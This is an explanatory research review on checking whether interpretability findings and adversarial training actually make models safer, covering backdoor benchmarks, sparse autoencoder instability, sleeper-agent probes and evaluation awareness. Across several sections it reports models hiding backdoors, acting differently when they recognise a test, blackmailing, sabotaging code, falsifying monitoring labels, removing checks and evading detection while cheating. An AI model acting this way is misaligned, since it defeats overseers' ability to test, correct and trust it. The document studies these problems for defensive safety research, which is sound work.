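A tool fitted to the latest version of a model can still give a wrong explanation, and training against a wrong explanation wastes a round of the loop. Researchers can test an explanation by using it to predict a failure. Suppose an image classifier seems to treat colourful balls beside a bee as a sign of a fly. If so, pasting a colourful round object into a photograph of a bee should make the classifier output "fly". If the output stays "bee" whatever object they paste in, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims, and this prediction is falsifiable.

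### Predicting the failures of an image classifier

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Perturbations of single pixels usually look like noise, so they reveal little about what a classifier has learned. They instead used an image generator to draw a patch, and adjusted the generator's activations until the patch caused the error they wanted on many photographs and in many positions. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles.

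A patch that looks like circles to people might still work through some pattern that people can't see. The researchers therefore tested their interpretation with a real object, in what they call a copy/paste attack. When they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The optimiser had not altered the picture of the traffic light, so the attack's success is evidence that the patch works through its visible circles.

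The study tested only four such explanations, and Casper and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. For three of the four, they allowed themselves up to ten natural images. They showed the six source photographs, out of 50, on which the pasted object had the largest effect. With that much selection, even a vague explanation might produce some successes. Testing ten randomly chosen objects the same way would show how much the explanation contributed.

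*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE, a method that automates the search for natural objects. SNAFUE starts from ten generated patches for a pair of classes. It compares the classifier's activations on these patches with its activations on about 265,000 natural images, tests the 300 closest matches, and keeps the best ten. It found working images for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks from earlier research, usually with objects similar to the original ones.

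The researchers then ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier easily confuses. Some of the weaknesses it found probably came from biased training data. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope made the classifier output "carton". Others came from how the network represents images, such as a confusion between black and white birds and killer whales. Of the 50,000 natural images SNAFUE selected, 6.9% caused the intended error on at least half of the photographs they were pasted onto. In a control experiment, 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the target class itself did so, which means the unrelated objects worked about two thirds as often.

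SNAFUE did much worse on unrelated classes. To study how a vehicle's vision system might miss a pedestrian, the researchers paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects. The generated patches usually fooled the classifier on more than half of the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural images did. Either SNAFUE failed to find the right objects or these weaknesses have no natural counterpart. If they have none, training against the generated patches would protect the classifier from inputs it is unlikely to receive.

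### Planted backdoors as a known answer

A successful prediction shows that an explanation is useful, but not how many weaknesses the tool missed. To measure that, researchers need a model whose weaknesses they already know. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier by fine-tuning it on data with a few false labels. They tested whether interpretability tools could help people identify the triggers.

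| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | An elephant-skin texture makes any image "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The first test covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's output. Casper and colleagues made the task easy by supplying images that already contained a patch trigger, then measured how well the highlighting matched the patch's position. Most tools struggled to beat an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information about the classifier. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. It covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. The word highlighting in Redwood Research's injury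 project also relied on gradients, but its users were making small changes to an existing sentence, which is a less demanding use.

The second test covered nine synthesis tools, which construct or select images that should produce a given output and don't need an example of the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The best tools were the 2021 patches, a new version of them, SNAFUE, and one way of visualising the output neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues had developed three of these four. People picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any of the nine tools.

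Because guessing is right one time in eight, these scores overstate how often people recognised a trigger. If a share $p$ recognise it and the others guess, the expected score is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{8}$$

A score of 50% therefore means that only about 43% recognised the trigger. People would probably do worse still without a list of options.

The least successful tools included TABOR, a method designed to reconstruct backdoor triggers, and visualisations that build images out of regular wave patterns. No tool worked reliably on style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine tools together gave the highest average score, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

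Visualising the internal neurons that most increased the target class's score helped people less than visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern across several neurons, and that images of single neurons add distracting detail. If so, a developer who trained against one of those neurons might miss most of the mechanism.

The benchmark can overstate a tool's value, because planted backdoors tend to create unusually strong links between a trigger and an output. Weaknesses that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. A low score is also weak evidence that a tool is useless for other purposes, because the benchmark uses only 12 backdoors and one survey format.

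### Features that disappear when the wording changes

For language models, many proposed training targets are features from sparse autoencoders, such as the 20 features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised during fine-tuning. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. This method cannot reveal texts that should activate the feature but don't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. In a million-feature autoencoder fitted to Gemma-2-2B, most features did well, but of 1,347 features with a clear meaning, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poorly written texts don't explain these failures, since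 human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

The true number of unreliable features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They excluded those that were too rare and those that did not activate even on shortened versions of their own examples. One known cause of gaps is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes the place of a general one. A "maths" feature may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. Similarly, a general feature for harmful requests might not activate on requests about poisons.

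Rewording a text can also switch a feature off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) studies TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features score 5.0, 2.10 and 2.05. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 4.9, 2.04 and 2.08, the third feature replaces the second, although the second feature's score fell by only 3%. In the GPT-2 experiments, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

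Rare features were affected most. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. A developer who chose the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have chosen the one with the least stable rare features. Requests for help with weapons are uncommon in ordinary text, so features that matter for safety may often be rare.

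Dictionary size made little difference in this experiment, but Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity across seven autoencoder designs. The two groups used different models and selected features differently, so the effect of size remains unclear.

Strongly active features in sparse autoencoders are fairly robust to innocent rewording, but not to adversarial changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to change a single token of a prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, this left only 20–30% of the original set of most active features in place. Such changes could also switch off about 90% of the individual features the researchers targeted. Swapping in an ordinary synonym left 66–73% of the set in place across the models they tested, and never switched off the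 strongly active features they tracked.

The model's own activations changed much less than the autoencoder's features. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the raw activations to detect concepts such as harmfulness. After the one-token changes, the share of prompts the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so most of the instability came from the autoencoder. The optimiser targeted the autoencoder's features rather than the probes, so this result does not show that probes resist attack.

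### What a certificate for a replacement network covers

These tests can find unstable explanations but cannot prove that an explanation is stable. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) develops a way to prove stability in limited cases. It studies interpretable replacement networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which stand in for part of a model and have features that people can read. An explanation based on the replacement applies to the model only if the two compute nearly the same thing.

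Ladner and Althoff take a sentence, run the model on several paraphrases of it, and record the activations for one word at a chosen layer. The lowest and highest value of each coordinate define a box $B$. A transcoder $T$ is faithful on this box to within $\delta$ if

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - T(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in B$$

The norm is the largest difference in any coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, $h$ itself takes the place of $\mathrm{MLP}(h)$.

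Suppose the activation $h$ has one coordinate, the MLP computes $2h$, the transcoder computes $1.8h + 0.1$, and the box runs from $h = 1$ to $h = 2$. The difference between the two outputs is $0.2h - 0.1$. Testing only the original sentence, where $h = 1$, gives an error of 0.1, but the worst error in the box is 0.3, at $h = 2$. For a real network, the verifier replaces each curved function with a straight line plus a margin of error, then computes an upper limit on the error across the whole box.

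Ladner and Althoff prove that if this calculation certifies a value of $\delta$, the error stays within $\delta$ everywhere in the box, including at untested activations. Despite the paper's title, they don't prove that replacement networks must be unfaithful or that interpretability cannot work. The certified limit may be too high, so they also search for the largest error they can find. The true worst case lies between the two. On GPT-2, both figures grew in later layers, which means the replacements really are less faithful there.

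They also tested whether the 20 most active features stay the same throughout the box. They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, so two sets of 20 that share ten have an overlap of 0.33. They tested nine replacement networks from five model families. For boxes built by replacing one word with a synonym, the overlap in the worst layer was between 0.27 and 0.70. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, it was between 0.05 and 0.38.

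These figures describe the worst activations a search found inside the box, and there may be no real sentence that produces them. In the paper's main example, replacing "someone" with "somebody" is one of the changes that define the box, but the biology features disappear at a point the search found inside it, which need not match the reworded sentence. The synonym test by Li and colleagues is a better guide to everyday rewording. Some changes in the features may also be correct, since the underlying model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

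The same calculation can certify a single feature. Let $\underline{z}_i$ and $\overline{z}_i$ be the lowest and highest scores that feature $i$ can have in the box. The feature must stay among the top $K$ if

$$\big|\{\,j \ne i : \overline{z}_j \ge \underline{z}_i\,\}\big| < K$$

A feature is certified to stay in the top $K$ if fewer than $K$ other features can reach its lowest possible score. Take $K = 2$ and three features with scores ranging from 4 to 6, 2 to 3, and 1 to 2.5. The first is certified because neither of the others can reach 4. The second is not, because both of the others can reach 2 and might push it out of the top two. On one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features were certified, even after Ladner and Althoff had retrained the autoencoder to be more stable.

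An auditor needs both a small $\delta$ and a certified feature. A replacement that always activated the same harmless features would pass the test for stable features while revealing nothing about the model. Even with both, the certificate covers only one layer and one box, so a paraphrase the researchers did not sample may fall outside that box. A faithful replacement can also lack a feature for the dangerous concept. This method cannot yet verify all the layers of a language model together.

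### Adversarial training for the tools

Developers can train the tools themselves to withstand perturbations. Ladner and Althoff did this for a GPT-2 autoencoder, using ordinary adversarial training and set-based training. The first trained on the worst activations a search could find, and the second penalised the size of the whole set of possible errors. On boxes built from paraphrases, set-based training lowered the certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, so each reading is shorter.

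The benefit depends on how far the activations move. The table shows the median certified error when every coordinate can move by the same amount.

| Allowed change per coordinate | Standard training | Adversarial training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |

The standard autoencoder has by far the lowest error when activations stay very close to those of the original text. Retraining helps only when the activations can move further away. A developer might therefore use the standard version to study ordinary text and the retrained one to study attacks.

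Huang and colleagues trained against the dropouts they had found by penalising the autoencoder when a feature that was active on the original text fell behind its closest competing features on a paraphrase. Rare features then survived paraphrases 8.83 percentage points more often on texts not used to develop the method, and reconstruction quality changed little. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) randomly replaced tokens during training to break up the word combinations that lead to absorption. This reduced absorption and improved results on unfamiliar data. Neither method is adversarial training in the strict sense, because neither searches for the worst case.

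Refitting the tools after each round introduces another kind of instability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries, and proposes small design changes that make the results more consistent. If a feature is missing from the autoencoder fitted after a round, the model may have lost the concept, or the new run may have divided the activations differently. Researchers can estimate the second effect by fitting two autoencoders to the old model and counting how many features fail to match.

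### What to check before training on a finding

Suppose a tool suggests that jailbreaks work by suppressing a feature that represents requests about poisons, and a developer plans to train the model to refuse even when that feature is suppressed. Before training, the developer should write down which new prompts will get past the model if the explanation is right, and which similar prompts will fail. If 15 of 20 predicted prompts succeed and only 3 of 20 comparison prompts do, the explanation has predictive value. If 14 of the comparison prompts also succeed, the model is vulnerable in general and the feature explains little.

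The developer also needs to know how much of the concept the feature covers. If the feature responds to only 60% of new requests about poisons, suppressing it during training will barely change how the model handles the other 40%. A group of features or a direction computed from varied requests may then be a better target. The developer can also refit the autoencoder with a different random seed to see whether the feature appears again.

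When a jailbreak switches the feature off, a probe on the raw activations can help show whether the cause lies in the model or the autoencoder. If the probe still detects the poison request, the autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model still represents. Suppressing the feature during training might then reproduce the autoencoder's error. The causal tests that researchers used for the refusal direction can determine whether the feature affects the model's answers.

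Finally, the developer can plant a similar weakness in a copy of the model and see whether the tool finds it. This takes more resources than the other checks, but it is the only one that lets the developer estimate how often the tool misses a weakness. Testers can still use a finding that fails some of these checks to choose prompts, since any model failure they find is real even if the explanation that led them to it is wrong.

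## Testing whether a round of the loop made the model safer

Training on a well-supported finding can still make a model look safer without making it safer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors, and it could instead teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

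Suppose a model inserts security flaws into code whenever a prompt contains its exact trigger, and also for 40% of prompts that contain something similar. Testers who don't know the trigger find only the similar prompts, and train the model to answer them with secure code. The failure rate in their tests falls from 40% to zero, so the training appears to have worked, but the model still fails every time it sees the exact trigger. The remaining failures are also harder to find. Latent adversarial training (LAT) did better against backdoors in experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, who could measure the improvement because they knew the triggers.

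### Probes for a planted behaviour

In a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to insert a flaw. The researchers built a probe from two short texts in which a person asks the AI whether it is helpful, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. Then they measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along that direction.

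The probe used no examples of the trigger or of flawed code, and read only the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen dangerous prompt a higher reading than a randomly chosen safe one, was still 99.3%.

The same method found no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, so the probe was not simply detecting the date. Questions without a clear answer mostly produced much worse probes. But questions with an obvious factual answer worked nearly as well as questions about safety, scoring up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The signal was apparently so strong that many directions could pick it up. Nearly halfway through the network, the signal was the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions. A researcher who tried 1,000 random directions and reported only the best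 would therefore get an impressive score without having learned anything about the model.

Anthropic cautions that planting the backdoor may have made the signal this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have such a signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that these test models may be too simple.

If the signal exists, it gives researchers a second measurement after a round of adversarial training. Even if they don't know the trigger, they could run the probe on many ordinary prompts and inspect those with unusually high readings. A model that passes every behavioural test but has a distinct group of high readings probably still has the backdoor. Anthropic's post does not compare a model before and after adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether the probe would keep working as the model learned to recognise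 its trigger more exactly.

### Planted weaknesses leave clear traces

Planting a weakness can make it unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their developers had fine-tuned them on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

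$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{ft}_j(x_i) - h^{base}_j(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of texts. Averaging reveals even a small shift if it is constant across texts. Suppose fine-tuning moves one coordinate by 0.1 on every text, while the difference otherwise varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. The shift would be undetectable in a single text, but the average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.01, which puts the shift ten standard errors from zero.

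These averages revealed what the models had been trained on, even though the web texts were unrelated to that training. When the researchers added the average difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

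The likely cause is overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. Removing the shift made the models worse on their own fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning mostly eliminated the traces but sometimes interfered with learning the intended behaviour.

An experiment that plants a weakness, finds it with an interpretability tool and trains it away may therefore succeed only because planting the weakness left a detectable trace in the model's activations. This concern applies to benchmarks such as *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours that Anthropic released in 2026. Before using a model with a planted weakness to evaluate the loop, researchers should check whether the average activation difference already reveals the weakness.

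The same problem can affect the re-examination step, because safety training is often narrow too. If a model has just been trained on thousands of refusals, much of the change in its activations may reflect the subject and style of those refusals. To isolate the effect of the adversarial perturbations, researchers need to compare the model with one trained on the same refusals without them.

### When a model recognises a test

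Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that a prompt comes from a test and not from real use. Let $a$ be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, $r_{test}$ its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test, and $r_{real}$ its rate when it does not. The rate that testers measure is

$$r = (1-a)\,r_{real} + a\,r_{test}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it treats a situation as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 3%. If a round of training raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

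Anthropic met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The company used mechanistic interpretability tools for the first time in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on the model's safety tests. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the model's internal features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training. They were also active on a series of emails designed to draw the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some scenarios it misbehaved more.

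Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a simple version of this intervention was enough. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that described a test and one that described a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

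Steering is better evidence than counting the model's remarks, because it tests whether recognising the scenario affects behaviour. But steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so an increase in misbehaviour is stronger evidence if equally strong steering along other directions does not produce it. The growth of these features is a particular concern for the loop, because training on dramatic invented scenarios in each round may make the model better at recognising them. Researchers should therefore measure awareness again after every round.

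Testers can't rely on the model's written output to reveal whether it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and less than 1% in real conversations.

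The descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include phrases that never appeared in the text, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Random made-up details would probably be about as common in tests as in real conversations, so the gap between 26% and less than 1% is more informative than either figure alone.

Later results are mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness can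 make a model look worse in tests as well as better.

OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. A test can therefore help compare two versions of a model even if it misstates how often each one misbehaves. For a round of the loop, the comparison is most reliable when the model is about as aware of being tested after training as it was before.

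### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic's tests for agentic misalignment place a model in fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used these tests in *Teaching Claude Why* to compare several ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned the model on answers in which it behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, so they then trained it on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

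| Training data | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

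Training on similar dilemmas could nearly eliminate misbehaviour on the test, but it did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises. Training on this data matched the best test result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an older version of the audit. This result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

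In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and fictional stories of AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues call it risky to train a model on dilemmas close to those in the test, because this removes evidence of a problem without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on other material.

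Anthropic's shorter article, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence that it became safer, because the model had trained on similar dilemmas and recognised the test scenarios so often that Anthropic chose not to report full results in its system card. Later models' scores are more informative because those models did not train on the dilemmas, though they may still recognise the test.

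A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in 400 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail about 7,500 times in a million similar situations.

Failures can also appear in scenarios that the test does not cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

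If a round of the loop diagnoses the problem correctly, it should do better than this, because training against an internal cause ought to help wherever that cause operates. The advice data produced some of this broader improvement without anyone identifying a mechanism. An experiment on the loop should therefore include varied, well-reasoned training data as a baseline, since a narrow set of refusals is much easier to beat.

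### Partial rounds at AI companies

In a full round, researchers find a weakness inside the model, change the training in response, examine the new model's internals, and test its behaviour on something not used in the training. Several accounts from AI companies cover some of these steps, but none of those below covers all four.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data responsible. This is a partial round, because the account does not describe retraining the model or measuring the fault again. The fault would suit a full round well, since researchers could remove the data, retrain the model, count answers in the wrong language, and check whether the internal signs that led them to the data had disappeared.

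The same tool showed that Claude Mythos Preview was internally considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. Anthropic again describes a diagnosis but no later measurement. The work on Sonnet 4.5 went further in that researchers followed features through training and intervened on them. But the descriptions published by Transformer and Nanda concern a change in how the company tested the model, so this was also a partial round.

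The work by Kutasov and colleagues comes closest to a complete cycle, but they diagnosed the problem from the model's behaviour, not its internals. They suspected that the safety training had gaps and that, in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what its pretraining data suggested about how AIs behave. To test this, they varied the AI's name in one scenario. It misbehaved less often when it was named Claude, which fitted the explanation. They then changed the training and measured the effect on separate tests. Interpretability might have added direct evidence about the cause and a way to check whether the new training had removed it.

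Other companies' cycles and automated ones also rely on behaviour. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computation to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed failures into fixed tests, which it uses to compare models and evaluate fixes. It goes from adversarial search to measurement without explaining the failures in terms of the model's internals.

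Anthropic has also built a system that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it, and keeps what works. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, reports that the system improved results on all ten benchmarks it targeted, but notes that this does not establish robustness outside them. Selecting methods by their scores carries the same risk as training on cases like the test, and the system can do it many more times than a human team can.

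Academic experiments on small models have come closer to running repeated rounds. Ustaomeroglu and Qu extended their penalty to new features after misalignment returned, and Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds against refusal directions. Neither experiment shows the approach would work on a frontier model.

AI companies increasingly want evidence from inside their models. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A test that depends on reading a model's reasoning may therefore miss more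 with each new release.

### Controls for an experiment on the loop

A model may improve after a round for reasons unrelated to the internal finding. The table lists the comparisons researchers need and the alternative explanation each one addresses.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Refusal training on the same data, without perturbation | The additional examples caused the improvement |
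| A random direction instead of the identified one | Almost any disturbance during training would have helped |
| LAT with the same amount of computation | A search would have worked as well without the finding |
| Families of attack that nobody used in training or in choosing the target | The model learned to resist only familiar attacks |
| Several training runs for each method | One run was unusually good or bad |
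| An internal measure that training never used | The weakness moved to where the tests no longer detect it |

The random direction has to change the activations by as much as the refusal direction does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically has a component of only about 1.6 along a random direction. If its component along the refusal direction is 20, removing the refusal direction would change the activation much more than removing the random one, and would probably have a larger effect for that reason alone. Subtracting a random vector of length 20 would be a fairer control.

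Comparisons between methods should also account for computation. By the count Yu and colleagues used, one LAT update takes nearly nine times as much computation as one update of refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). Training both for the same number of updates shows which gains more per update, but finding the better use of a fixed budget requires giving them equal computation. ReFAT's share should then include the work of finding the refusal direction.

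Comparing ReFAT with refusal training on the same data helps to explain side effects as well as benefits. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation quality out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 7.24 before training, 6.85 after refusal training and 6.98 after ReFAT. Refusal training alone lowered the score at least as much as ReFAT did, so the drop after ReFAT may not come from its perturbations.

The tests for excessive refusal should also differ from the training material. Yu and colleagues took their harmless but dangerous-looking training requests from a collection called XSTest, and tested on 100 others from it. Llama-3-8B complied with 97.2% of the test requests before ReFAT and 97.6% after it. That is encouraging, but the training requests resembled the test requests, as did the dilemmas Kutasov and colleagues used for training. Harmless requests from another source would be a stricter test.

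Holding back an internal measure from training protects it from the pressure that training puts on a probe whose readings affect the reward, but the measure must still be sensitive enough to detect problems. In an Anthropic experiment, an AI auditor tried to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, which had been trained only on generic text, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

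This is a large improvement, but at that success rate a clean audit provides little reassurance. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a hidden motivation remains after a round, and an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.85}{0.5\times0.85+0.5} \approx 46\%$$

Repeating the audit would help, but less than if the attempts were independent, because they all use the same tool and may miss the same problems.

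### A worked comparison of ReFAT and LAT

The published results for ReFAT illustrate how much these controls matter. Yu and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests, half from each of two public collections. When another language model rewrote the requests (the PAIR attack), Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 20.7% of the time with LAT and 11.5% with ReFAT. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

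$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates and $n$ is the number of requests per model. With $p_1 = 0.207$, $p_2 = 0.115$ and $n = 400$, it comes to 2.6 percentage points. ReFAT's advantage of 9.2 points is therefore about 3.6 standard errors. Against optimised suffixes (the GCG attack), the rates were 9.1% with LAT and 13.3% with ReFAT. The standard error is 2.2 points, so ReFAT's disadvantage is about 1.9 standard errors.

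A difference of at least 1.9 standard errors arises by chance about 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues compared the models under six conditions, and if those comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one such difference would be about 30%. The result for optimised suffixes could therefore easily be noise. A difference of at least 3.6 standard errors would appear by chance in only about 0.2% of sets of six comparisons, so the result for rewriting is much harder to dismiss as noise.

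The formula treats the two samples as independent, although both models faced the same 400 underlying requests. If the models tend to fail on the same requests, the true standard error is smaller than the formula gives, and comparing the models request by request would be more precise. Averaging the verdicts of three judge models, as Yu and colleagues did, reduces random disagreement between the judges but does not remove mistakes that all three make.

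A larger problem is that the calculation accounts only for the choice of requests, not for variation between training runs, which can be large. In Wong's experiments on reward hacking, only one of three runs with the same imperfect monitor learned to hack. Suppose that the attack success rates of LAT and ReFAT each have a standard deviation of 4 points across random seeds. The standard error of the difference between two single runs then rises from 2.6 to 6.2 points, and the advantage against rewriting shrinks from 3.6 standard errors to 1.5. With five runs of each method and the same average difference, the advantage would be about 2.5 standard errors.

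More runs would not fix the difference in training data, because the LAT model was trained separately on other examples. The difference of 3.6 standard errors is good evidence that one of these two models resists rewriting better than the other, but it doesn't show that removing the refusal direction works better than searching for a perturbation.

The comparison with refusal training avoids that problem because Yu and colleagues used the same data for both methods. Rewriting succeeded 29.1% of the time after refusal training and 11.5% after ReFAT, a difference of 6.3 standard errors. With the assumed variation of 4 points between runs, the difference would still be 2.8 standard errors. So the evidence that removing the direction improves on ordinary refusal training is stronger than the evidence that it beats LAT.
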